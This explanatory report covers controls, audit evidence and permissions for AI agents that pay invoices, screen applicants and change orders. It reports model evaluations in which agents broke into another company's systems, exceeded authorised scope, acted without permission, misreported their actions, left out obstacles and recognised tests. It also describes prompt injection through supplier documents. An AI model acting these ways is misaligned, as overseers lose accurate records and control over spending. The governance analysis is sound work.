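# AI agents in accounts payable, hiring and supply chains: where controls, audit evidence and accountability are needed

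## What these agents do, and what model testing leaves open

An AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that takes a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out through other software. Companies have begun to use agents for administrative work that clerks, recruiters and buyers used to do, such as paying suppliers' invoices, sorting job applications and adjusting stock orders. Most of this work is routine, and the stakes in a single case are often modest, but each act has an effect outside the computer. For example, money leaves an account, or a supplier starts making goods that the company will have to buy. A company that uses an agent for this work therefore has to decide what the agent may do, what record it must leave and which employee is accountable for the result.

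Developers test language models at length before release. Those tests cover only some of how a buyer will use the models in an office, though the buyer may assume they cover all of it.

### Rules, bots and agents

Offices automated these jobs long before language models existed. The simplest form is a fixed rule, such as paying any invoice whose total is within two per cent of the order and holding the rest. A scripted bot repeats recorded steps, such as opening an attachment, copying the amount into the accounting system and pressing "submit". Both do the same thing with the same input every time, so an auditor can read the rule or the script and know what will happen. A bot typically fails, however, when a supplier moves the total elsewhere on the page.

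Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, lists four abilities that separate an agent from a model that only answers prompts. An agent interprets a goal and breaks it into tasks, uses outside tools and data, keeps track of its progress from step to step, and revises its plan partly on its own. For example, an invoice agent can read an unfamiliar layout, find that the delivery note is missing, search a mailbox for it and write to the supplier. Agents are also less predictable than earlier software. Bain, the management consultancy, describes them as probabilistic where earlier software was deterministic, so the same input can produce different actions at different times.

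Companies also chain agents together. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) contrasts a single agent, which might compare an invoice with other documents, with an "agentic workflow". In the workflow, an orchestrator agent assigns specialised agents to compare the documents, research discrepancies and correspond with the supplier, then routes the resolved case for final approval. Han treats this arrangement as a hidden layer of policy, because changing which agent acts when, or what information each receives, can alter the outcome even if the model stays the same.

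### An invoice, an applicant and an order

Three invented cases show the ordinary run of the work.

A manufacturer orders 400 bearings at €12 each and receives an invoice for €4,800. An AI agent performs a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. All three agree, so the agent posts the invoice to the ledger and schedules the payment without any employee looking at the invoice. If the warehouse had recorded only 380 bearings, the agent would have had to hold the invoice, ask someone, or treat the shortfall as small enough to ignore. A fixed rule would specify how large a shortfall to ignore, but an agent with loose instructions may infer the limit from past cases.

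Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for a customer-service job. A hiring agent scores each CV against the job description, passes the top 40 to a recruiter and sends the others a refusal. The applicant in 41st place may have missed the cut by a fraction of a point. Mistaken rejections are hard to detect because the applicants seldom learn that anything went wrong, whereas an unpaid supplier will complain within weeks.

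A retailer's agent monitors sales and stock. When heaters sell fast in a cold week, the agent raises its forecast, increases an open purchase order from 1,000 units to 1,500, and sends the change to the supplier. Once the supplier accepts, the retailer must pay for the extra 500 heaters whether or not the cold lasts. The invoice agent could check its work against two other documents, but this agent has only a forecast, which may be sensible and still turn out wrong.

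### The accountant's terms

Accountants call the procedures around such acts internal controls. Examples are the three-way match and a second signature on large payments. Internal controls give reasonable assurance that a company's operations, reporting and legal compliance go as intended, but not certainty, because no affordable procedure catches everything. Internal control over financial reporting, or ICFR, is the part that helps keep the published accounts reliable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a US public company must assess ICFR every year, usually against the framework of COSO, a joint body of accounting and finance associations. That assessment can cover an agent that posts invoices to the company's ledger. It generally does not cover an agent that rejects job applicants, although employment law applies to those rejections.

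Separation of duties means that no single person or system may both start and approve the same transaction. A clerk who can both add suppliers and release payments could invent a supplier and pay it. KPMG warns that an agentic workflow can combine such roles in one orchestrated process, and that the risk grows when the agents share a model. Two employees bring different perspectives to a transaction, but a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once. An "approver" agent that runs on the same model as the "preparer" agent may therefore be a much weaker check than a second employee. KPMG gives no measured error rates to support this argument, but the reasoning is sound enough to act on.

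An exception is a case set aside for further handling because it fails a rule or falls below a confidence threshold, such as the invoice for 400 bearings when only 380 arrived. A control point is a step in a workflow where an agent's action calls for a limit, a record or a responsible person. The retailer hardly needs a control point for drafting the larger order, but does need one for sending it.

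### How far companies have gone

*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,719 responses between May 4 and June 8. It defined agents as systems, based on foundation models, that autonomously plan and execute several steps of a workflow. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

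The percentages for any single function are far lower. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a summary of the same survey in the trade publication IDM, puts information technology first at 12 per cent of all respondents, followed by knowledge management at 11, software engineering at 10 and, in last place, manufacturing at 3. Human resources and supply chain management fall between 3 and 10 per cent, and the survey does not list accounts payable separately. The 40 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many large companies let agents pay invoices or reject applicants.

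These are also self-reports from an online survey, in which each respondent judges what counts as "scaling". The headline figures don't show how much authority the agents hold, which is what matters most for controls. An agent that drafts a reply to a supplier and an agent that pays the supplier can each count as one deployment.

### What developers and outside institutes test

In a model safety evaluation, the developer or an outside institute tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, before or apart from any particular use. Developers publish the results in what is called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), issued on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards against misuse.

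Outside testing can lead a developer to change its model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release and tested several variants with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the system-level biological classifiers switched off, one early variant rarely refused the requests in a test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The public has good reason to want this testing done, but it has almost no bearing on whether an agent will pay the same invoice twice.

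Tests of alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour follows what people want, are more relevant to office work. After agents in an internal test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, OpenAI built one such test for GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched that September. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of them. OpenAI's safety overview also describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Results like these would be useful to a company about to give an agent write access to its ledger, even though the developer designed and ran the tests.

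### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, a test of this kind led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company announced the decision on September 28. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and was also weak in how it reported its work to the user.

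Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two ways. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to external tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about which actions it had and had not taken. In accounts payable, the first fault would mean the agent paying an invoice it should have held, and the second would put a false entry in the log that an auditor later reads. OpenAI found both faults before any customer had connected the model to a payment system, using tests that few customers could have run themselves. This is the best argument for taking model evaluation seriously.

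Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for a model's tendency to give up when a task meets friction. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Persistence helps a programmer who wants a stubborn bug fixed, but much of the friction in a payment process is deliberate. A payment is meant to stop when an approval is missing, the supplier is blocked or the quantities don't match. A developer has to strike one balance for a very wide range of customers, and a model persistent enough to draft a spreadsheet well is too persistent to release cash.

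A good result on one version also does not carry over to the next. GPT-6 Astra had the clean score on the scope test, but its intended successor regressed within weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived nearly two months after the decision to scrap the prior release. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card as saying that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness. This makes test results a weaker guide to workplace behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

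### What only the deployer knows

Even a perfect test of the model would miss facts that are known only to the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own process. The first of these is what the agent is permitted to do. A developer does not know whether the invoice agent can only read the ledger or can also change a supplier's bank details. A model that never exceeds its authorised scope offers little protection if the company has set that scope too wide. Bain points out that an agent with a correct identity and scope can still take catastrophic action within its legitimate permissions.

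People outside the company can't see its data or approval rules either. If the company's files list a supplier twice under slightly different names, an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still pay the same bill twice. Company policy, and sometimes unwritten habit, determines whether an order above €10,000 needs a second signature and who signs when the purchasing manager is away.

The number of mistakes an agent makes depends on how much work it handles as well as its error rate. If an agent mishandles one invoice in a thousand, a firm with 50 invoices a month will see a mistake about every twenty months, while a firm with 40,000 will see about forty every month. The people affected also differ between deployments. In hiring, whether a ranking disadvantages older applicants depends on who applies, what the employer asks for and where it sets the cutoff, none of which exists when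 the developer runs its tests.

A model that respects boundaries in tests is likely to make fewer bad payments wherever it is used, so a buyer should prefer it. But choosing a better model does not set a payment limit or establish which employee is accountable for the remaining errors. Bain also notes that an agent that did well in evaluation can misbehave after launch if its data, model or tools change. Vendor certificates do not resolve these issues, since KPMG says they generally do not address the risk points in a company's own process.

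### The same model with more authority

Han argues that the same AI capability creates different demands depending on how much authority an organisation gives it, and distinguishes four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the agent can deny the loan itself, the bank must later be able to explain the denial and open it to audit and review, even if the model is the same.

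Han's examples come from finance. The table sets the one for credit beside the three invented cases, with the same scale applied to them.

| Authority | Credit (Han) | Invoice | Applicant | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data | Gathers the order and delivery record | Summarises the CV | Reports stock and sales |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | Proposes payment or a hold | Proposes a ranking | Proposes a new quantity |
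| Act with approval | Issues approved terms | Pays after a clerk approves | Sends refusals after a recruiter approves | Sends the change after a buyer approves |
| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or prices | Matches and pays | Ranks and rejects | Changes the order and sends it |

Han defines the "Verifiability Gap" of a single decision, in simplified notation, as G = max(0, R(A) − V). A is the authority the agent exercised, R(A) is the amount of verification that authority requires, and V is the amount the retained evidence can supply to a particular auditor at a particular time. If a company moves its agent from recommending payments to making them and keeps the same thin records, R(A) rises, V stays the same and a gap can open, even though the model has not changed. The gap does not depend on whether the decision was correct or fair, so a bank may have made the right decision on a loan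 and still be unable to show how it made it.

The argument has limits. Han's four studies examine how organisations lose the ability to reproduce past decisions. They do not test the theory's premise that demands for proof rise with authority. Bank examiners may also ask for the reasons behind a loan denial months later, while no comparable official will ask a retailer about 500 heaters. The amount of proof required at a given level of authority will therefore vary by function, and hiring probably resembles lending more than purchasing does.

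The levels are also less distinct in practice than in a table. A recruiter who opens only the 40 applications an agent put forward has in effect let it reject the other 560, even if the company's records describe the agent as making recommendations.

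## Finding the steps that need a control

An agent's label on file can misdescribe what it does, so a company has to trace the agent's actual work to find where a limit or a record is missing. The company first lists every agent in use, then writes out each agent's steps in order and asks the same five questions about each step. Many steps will need no control of their own, so staff can focus on the few that do.

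### Listing the agents

COSO, the body behind the usual framework for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), gives detailed instructions for such a list. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) says a company should list every active and planned use of generative AI, with the owner, purpose, data sources, model, type of deployment and criticality of each.

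COSO's sample entry is for an invoice extraction tool owned by the accounts payable team. The tool reads the header and line-item fields of suppliers' PDFs. It runs on GPT-4o, an outside provider's model, in a private cloud, and its criticality is moderate. An auditor could learn from the entry whom to ask about the tool, but not whether it can write to the ledger. For an agent, write access matters more than which model it uses. The register in *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, includes a field for authority. Uniqus also recommends a separate row for each capability in each workflow, so an agent that both reads and posts invoices would take up two rows.

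Agents that nobody formally approved are harder to list. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find "shadow AI", which runs outside the IT department's oversight. Uniqus points to departmental experiments that became routine and to features in subscribed software that an administrator switched on or a vendor's update added. A staff survey may find the experiments but will probably miss the update, because a recruiter whose software began ranking CVs last month may think of it as a better sort order. The company therefore has to check the settings of its existing software and ask vendors what has changed. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* extends oversight to service organisations, which would include an outside firm that runs the company's payroll.

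Uniqus advises companies to test the register for completeness from time to time. One way is to check which user accounts made last month's ledger entries, refusals and order changes. An account that belongs to neither an employee nor a listed agent shows a gap in the register. This test misses any agent that works under an employee's login, which is one reason to give every agent its own identity from a central system, as the Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends.

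### Sorting them by capability

COSO classifies each use by what the AI does, because product names change too often to serve as categories. It has eight capability types:

1. extracting data from documents and other sources
2. cleaning and combining data
3. processing and reconciling transactions
4. orchestrating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously
5. making judgments and forecasts
6. monitoring activity for anomalies
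7. retrieving and summarising information
8. working with a person through a chat interface

Transaction processing includes matching suppliers' invoices to purchase orders. The risks COSO names for this work include "threshold creep", in which the limit for automatic handling loosens over time, and conflicts that arise when the same person configures the tool and reviews its output. In one of COSO's illustrations, a wrong currency setting at a shared services centre makes the tool flag many good matches as exceptions. This delays the month-end close by two days, although no false entry reaches the books.

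In workflow orchestration, agents coordinate a multi-step task, such as preparing a package of reconciliations for review, with little human input. The main danger is that routing rules can undo the separation of duties without anyone deciding to. COSO describes an internal-audit workflow that sends a control-testing project to a junior employee because someone filled in the "expertise" field incorrectly, even though the approval policy has not changed.

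The invoice agent from the earlier example extracts data and processes transactions, and it orchestrates if it also chases missing documents. The hiring agent extracts data and makes judgments. The retailer's agent forecasts, then processes a transaction. These types help a company predict how an agent will fail, but not how much a failure matters, since automatic payments of €50 and €5 million are the same type.

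### Five questions for each step

To judge how much a step matters, the company asks:

1. What does the step commit the company to?
2. Whom does it affect?
3. Can the company undo it?
4. Whose authority does the agent use?
5. What proof does the step leave?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed a governance framework for AI agents, which the government launched on January 22, 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). A revised version followed on May 20, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, what the agent can access, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions can be reversed.

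IMDA warns that a change becomes hard to undo once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. It also recommends recording whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. As a rule of thumb, that user should not be able to give the agent permissions that the user lacks.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, used such questions to sort its internal IT requests. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. Updates to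 the chart of accounts are in the middle group. They arrive as IT requests but can change where later invoices are recorded in the ledger, so a map limited to the finance department might miss them. Dayos reports annual licence savings of $121,000 but no error rate, so the case does not show how well the sorting worked.

### One invoice, one application, one order

The five questions need a sixth, about who controls what the agent reads at each step. When the agent reads the PDF invoice for 400 bearings, the five questions would not identify a need for a control, because reading commits the company to nothing and is easy to repeat. But the supplier wrote the invoice, and Uniqus points out that an instruction hidden in a supplier's file must not be able to widen the agent's permissions or change where it sends the case.

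Matching doesn't commit the company to anything either, but it determines whether an employee will see the invoice. Posting the €4,800 changes the ledger. An accountant can reverse the entry, but a mistake may affect other figures first. Uniqus notes that unmatched receipts at the end of a period can feed into the estimate of goods received but not yet invoiced, so a timing error can become an error in the accounts. Releasing the payment is more serious because the company may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. The agent is using the spending authority of whoever delegated it, and the evidence for the payment should include the order, the delivery record, the match result and any approval.

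The agent's job description may also omit updating suppliers' bank details. Suppliers send new bank details to the same mailbox as their invoices, and an agent with access to supplier records could change the details on file. According to Uniqus, payment fraud is most concentrated in those records.

In the hiring case, the agent contacts no one when it scores the 600 CVs. The decision comes at the cutoff, which eliminates 560 applicants, and they learn of it when they receive refusals. An employer can withdraw a refusal, but only if someone notices the mistake before another candidate takes the job. The authority to reject applicants belongs to the hiring manager, who may have meant to delegate only the sorting. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and at final selection. The shortlisting checkpoint protects rejected applicants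 only if the recruiter also looks below the cutoff.

Hiring also requires different evidence from accounts payable. An invoice's record can show whether the agent paid it correctly, but the score and criteria recorded for one rejected applicant cannot show whether the cutoff excluded older applicants at a higher rate. To check that, the employer needs the results for the whole pool, including everyone it rejected.

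If the retailer's agent raises its forecast and changes an order from 1,000 heaters to 1,500 in the company's own system, a buyer can change the figure back. After the supplier accepts the new order, the buyer can no longer do that alone. IMDA gives a similar example, in which an agent generates a false stock figure and later steps reorder far too much or too little. The audit evidence has to include the sales and stock data as they stood on the day the agent changed the order, because judging the order by later figures could make a sensible decision seem wrong or a poor one seem right.

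In the table, the first four control points are common to all three functions. Each of the others belongs to one.

| Control point | Invoice | Application | Order change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside material | Supplier's PDF or email | CV | Supplier's reply | Limits on what the text can make the agent do |
| Applying a cutoff | Shortfall to ignore | Score that ends the shortlist | Increase to send without a buyer | A written value with an owner |
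| Acting on an outsider | Payment | Refusal | Revised order | An authority limit, a record and a responsible person |
| Changing the agent's settings | Matching tolerance | Job criteria | Forecast rules | Approval and a record of versions |
| Posting to the ledger | Supplier's bill | – | – | A link to the order and delivery record |
| Editing bank details | Supplier's account | – | – | Approval by someone independent |
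| Comparing groups | – | Selection rates | – | Results for the whole pool |
| Accepting a forecast | – | – | Expected sales | The data as they stood that day |

A diagram of an agent's steps may not show the control point for changes to its settings, because people usually make those changes. Uniqus treats an untracked edit to an agent's instructions as an unauthorised program change, even though the edit is in ordinary English.

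IMDA lists making payments and sending communications among its examples of irreversible actions that call for human approval. Taken literally, that would cover every payment, refusal and order change in the table. In the same framework, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale, so a company still has to decide which of these actions can go ahead within a limit and which must wait for a person's approval.

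### When management relies on the output

For the financial steps, the amount of proof needed depends partly on whether management relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, reliance means that management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works. In one COSO example, management relies on the AI because the system matches journal entries to their supporting documents and management approves the posting from that output alone. COSO doesn't count it as reliance if the AI only suggests matches and the control owner repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review.

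A person approves the result in both examples, but the company is relying on the agent if that person looks at nothing besides the agent's answer. Where there is reliance, COSO expects the company to meet the usual evidence standards for ICFR. The company should document the instructions, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. Without reliance, it may need proportionately less documentation and evidence.

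When an agent posts the bearings invoice without human review, the company is relying on the agent if management counts its match as evidence that the control works. Having a clerk repeat the match on a sample reduces that reliance, but the definition sets no minimum sample size. A company could check one invoice in a thousand and claim that it does not rely on the agent. An auditor should probably resist that claim, because the other 999 postings would depend on the agent's work alone.

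The definition applies only to financial reporting, so COSO's rules on the evidence needed for reliance do not cover the hiring agent's refusals. However, COSO lists employment decisions among the uses that a company's acceptable-use policy should limit.

### Whether the existing framework is enough

COSO's Internal Control – Integrated Framework of 2013 has five components and 17 principles, which cover matters such as fraud risk and clear lines of responsibility. COSO calls it a "durable foundation" for governing generative AI, provided companies account for the technology's particular traits. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), the February guidance is neither a formally issued framework nor an update to the 2013 one.

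In *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, staff at Financial Executives International (FEI), one of COSO's own sponsors, call the COSO framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements sound but argue that neither was designed for AI that makes, influences or validates reporting decisions. Internal control assumes that a person reviewed and approved something and left a record. But even the people responsible for a language model may be unable to inspect the logic behind its answers. In Internal Auditor's *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, the head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, another sponsor, similarly describes generative AI as advancing faster than most governance frameworks were built to handle.

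FEI's and COSO's positions are closer than they sound. FEI sells its own framework for $195, which gives it a reason to stress the gap. It recommends testing outcomes without auditing the inside of the model. COSO likewise wants companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, and its list of validation methods includes all four of FEI's control approaches. Both keep the 2013 principles and differ mainly over how much new guidance companies need to apply them.

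A more practical disagreement concerns what a company should examine. COSO's guidance sorts risks by capability, while Uniqus argues that the unit of control is the whole workflow, including its data, permissions, human review and recovery arrangements. KPMG also tells companies to review the process from end to end, because an assessment by capability can miss what happens to information at a hand-off. Suppose the bearings come in boxes of ten. One component reads "40 boxes" correctly and another compares quantities correctly, but neither converts boxes into bearings. Each component would pass its own test, but the workflow would still hold a valid invoice or, with looser settings, pay a wrong one.

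One of COSO's own cases supports the wider view. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change, and no expense went into the books. The team found the omission through its ordinary month-end comparison of actual and expected figures, a check outside the AI tool. A map that covered only the tool would have left out the check that caught the error. Uniqus sells advice on such projects and so gains from a broad scope, but the argument doesn't depend on its authority. Companies can still use COSO's types within the wider map, as Uniqus does, to predict how each part might fail.

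If a company maps its workflows only for ICFR, the map leaves out the hiring agent's refusals, even if it covers whole workflows. The map would probably include the order agent, because Uniqus counts an agent as within ICFR if, for example, it supports a financial control, initiates or records a transaction, or can affect a significant account.

Singapore's framework starts from what an agent can do to the world outside it, so it has no such boundary. The risks it names include biased hiring decisions and biased choice of suppliers. Its four parts cover limiting risk in advance, making people accountable, technical controls and users' responsibilities. The May revision added system complexity and third-party agents to the risk factors. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also notes new practices on automation bias, people's tendency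 to trust a system too much. These additions are more useful than COSO's test for reliance to a company whose hiring agent came as part of a vendor's product.

Compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework does not make COSO's distinction between reliance and non-reliance, so a finance team could follow its advice on approvals and logs and still not know whether an auditor would accept an agent's invoice match as evidence. A company that uses agents for all three functions will probably need IMDA's questions for every step and COSO's evidence rules for the steps that affect the ledger.

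## Setting what an agent is allowed to do

Once a company knows which steps need a control, it has to decide what the agent may do at each one. It has to choose the identity the agent works under, where its permissions come from, what limits apply and which actions are reserved for people. It also has to choose the software that enforces these decisions, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions fails if the model doesn't follow it.

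### A login of its own

The quickest way to connect an agent to an accounting system is to give it an existing login, such as an employee's or a service account that several programs share. The ledger will show that the shared account posted an invoice, but not whether the invoice agent, a nightly script or an IT contractor did it. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail, and suggests asking vendors whether each of their agents has its own user ID.

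NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a post on August 27, 2026, about companies repeating identity practices that have caused security problems for decades. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, describes two of these practices. When users lend an agent their own credentials, it becomes hard to establish who carried out a transaction. Long-lived API keys, the passwords one program uses to call another, can end up in configuration files or logs, where a thief can steal them. NIST advises giving an agent that runs briefly a credential that expires quickly and covers only what the task needs. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital passes that software presents in place of a password.

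A company can learn little about an agent from a separate login alone. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose linking each login to the agent's entry in the company's register, which names its human owner. Separate logins also let a company shut off one agent without stopping other programs that would otherwise share its account. Much of the technology is already on the market. Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, lists agent identity services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

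Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for NIST, was published in February and drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) followed in October, with ten principles that draw on those responses. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the log of its own actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. For now, a company can use the principles as questions for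 vendors, but it would be hard to certify a product against them.

### Inherited or granted permissions

An agent with its own identity may still have the same permissions as the employee it works for. This is convenient because nobody has to draw up a separate list. But most employees hold more permissions than they use. A purchasing manager may be able to edit supplier records and read contracts across the company, but use only a small part of that access in an ordinary week. An agent can go through all those records and contracts in minutes. @IT reports NIST's concern that an agent with a user's full permissions could reach data nobody meant it to see, delete files, or find stray credentials and use them to extend its access.

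If the company grants permissions to the agent directly, the agent starts with none. The company might let the invoice agent read orders and delivery records, post matched invoices and propose payments, but not edit bank details. But every new task needs another request, and an administrator who tires of the requests may grant too many permissions at once.

A company can combine the two methods by letting the agent do only what both the user's permissions and its own allow. This follows IMDA's rule that users should not pass on permissions they lack. It also stops a finance director from giving payroll access to an agent that lacks it.

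When an agent deals with another company, that company also needs proof of the agent's permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) uses the term *authenticated delegation* for a method of assigning tasks that lets third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the particular action. For the retailer's order of 1,500 heaters, the supplier could confirm that an agent sent the change on behalf of a named buyer and that the buyer had authorised it to change orders. Without confirming that authorisation, the supplier might start production on an order that the retailer later disowns. The paper notes that the mechanism can be similar to the one that gives a calendar app access to a user's calendar, although agents call for more care.

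Agents also pass permissions to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that carry their own limits and use cryptography to ensure that each onward transfer can narrow the permissions but never widen them. A model may still choose how much to hand over in the first place, and the cryptography does not prevent a poor choice.

### A limit for each payment and for the day

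Most companies already cap what an employee can approve in one go. For an agent, the cap on a single payment gives a poor idea of how much money is at risk, because the agent can make so many payments before anyone notices a fault. The worst case is a simple product:

exposure = payments per hour × limit per payment × hours until detection

If an agent makes 40 payments an hour with a limit of $5,000 per payment, and a problem takes six hours to detect, up to $1.2 million can leave the company even though each of the 240 payments is within the agent's authority.

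| Arrangement | Most that can leave |
|---|---|
| 40 payments an hour, $5,000 each, six hours | $1,200,000 |
| Same, with the limit cut to $1,000 | $240,000 |
| Same as the first, with detection in one hour | $200,000 |
| Same as the first, with a daily total of $50,000 | $50,000 |

A daily limit of $50,000 caps each day's loss at that amount, however long detection takes. If every payment were at the $5,000 maximum, the agent would reach the cap after ten payments, in a quarter of an hour. The cap resets the next morning, so a fault that nobody notices overnight can cost another $50,000.

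The total also has to be high enough for the agent's ordinary work. An agent that makes 40 payments an hour for eight hours makes 320 a day, so a $50,000 total allows an average of about $156 per payment. If the average invoice is $1,500, the agent will reach the total within the first hour and the rest of the day's suppliers will have to wait. Such a company needs a much higher overall total, which gives less protection. It can recover some of that protection by setting smaller totals where mistakes are more likely, such as one combined total for all suppliers that joined in the past month. A total for each supplier also catches a $9,000 bill that arrives as two $4,500 invoices.

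Limits on totals are harder to enforce than limits on single payments because the software has to keep count. Suppose $5,000 of the day's total remains and two payments of $4,000 come up at the same instant. If the software checks both before it subtracts either, both go through. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for such checks that avoids this by reserving the amount in one indivisible step before issuing a single-use credential. The protocol looks up an agent's limits in the same record of authority that governs human delegates, so a company would not have to maintain separate rules for its agents.

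The same reasoning applies outside payments. A hiring agent can send 560 refusals in a minute, so the employer could make it pause after the first 50 until a recruiter has reviewed them. An order agent allowed to add at most 100 units at a time can still add 1,000 in ten steps. A limit on the total open order would prevent this.

### Acts that stay with people

Some actions should stay outside the agent's authority, whatever the amount. Gong and colleagues sort the parts of a control system by how much of the work software can do. Software can enforce a spending limit or require two signatures. It can record that a warehouse worker signed for 400 bearings, but it cannot confirm that they all arrived. It also cannot judge whether the limit was sensible or whether the approver understood the request, and it cannot bear legal responsibility. They also leave it to people to correct an instruction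 that satisfied every rule but was still wrong.

An agent should not be able to raise its own limits, change the rules that check it or approve its own exceptions. If it can edit its $5,000 limit, the limit applies only until the agent changes it. The agent also shouldn't hold the credentials for changing the software that checks it. Likewise, an agent used in hiring shouldn't set the criteria or the cutoff, and one used in purchasing shouldn't decide how much the company is willing to commit based on a forecast.

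A company can also reserve too many decisions for people. According to @IT, NIST warns that people who receive constant approval requests may start to approve them by reflex. NIST points to work on "flight plans", in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and software stops the agent if it leaves that range.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

A company could write all of these limits into the agent's instructions, but the agent might not always keep to them. The model processes an instruction such as "never pay more than $5,000" together with all its other input, and its output can vary from one run to the next. Some of that input comes from outsiders, and an invoice, a CV or a supplier's email can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. This problem, known as prompt injection, arises because a model has no dependable way to distinguish the instructions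 it should follow from other text.

A control gate is a fixed software check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each action the agent proposes. It compares only set fields, such as the amount, payee and order number, with stored rules, so the agent's reasoning and any persuasive wording do not affect the result. The same request under the same conditions gets the same result. The principles that Biometric Update summarises also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

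The gate has to cover every way the agent can make a payment. If the agent can also reach the bank through an old service account, it can bypass the check. The gate is also only as reliable as the information it uses. A gate that checks amounts and order numbers will let through a false invoice for $4,900 if it matches a false order.

*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes financial agents that have their facts right but lack permission to act on them. In one example, a trading system reserves funds for an order and later treats the reservation as permission to send it, without checking the current price or risk limit. A similar mistake is possible in accounts payable, where approving a purchase order sets money aside but does not approve the invoice. The paper recommends checking authority again at the moment of action, because circumstances may have changed.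 For example, a supplier may have been blocked since the last check.

The researchers' evidence is limited. The prototype gave the expected answer in all 616 test cases, but the researchers wrote both the cases and the reference answers, and they describe the result as conformance to a specification, not a measure of safety. A digital-asset platform also used part of the system with real customers. An operational team separate from the developers reviewed it favourably, but the paper gives no figures from that review.

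### From proposal to payment

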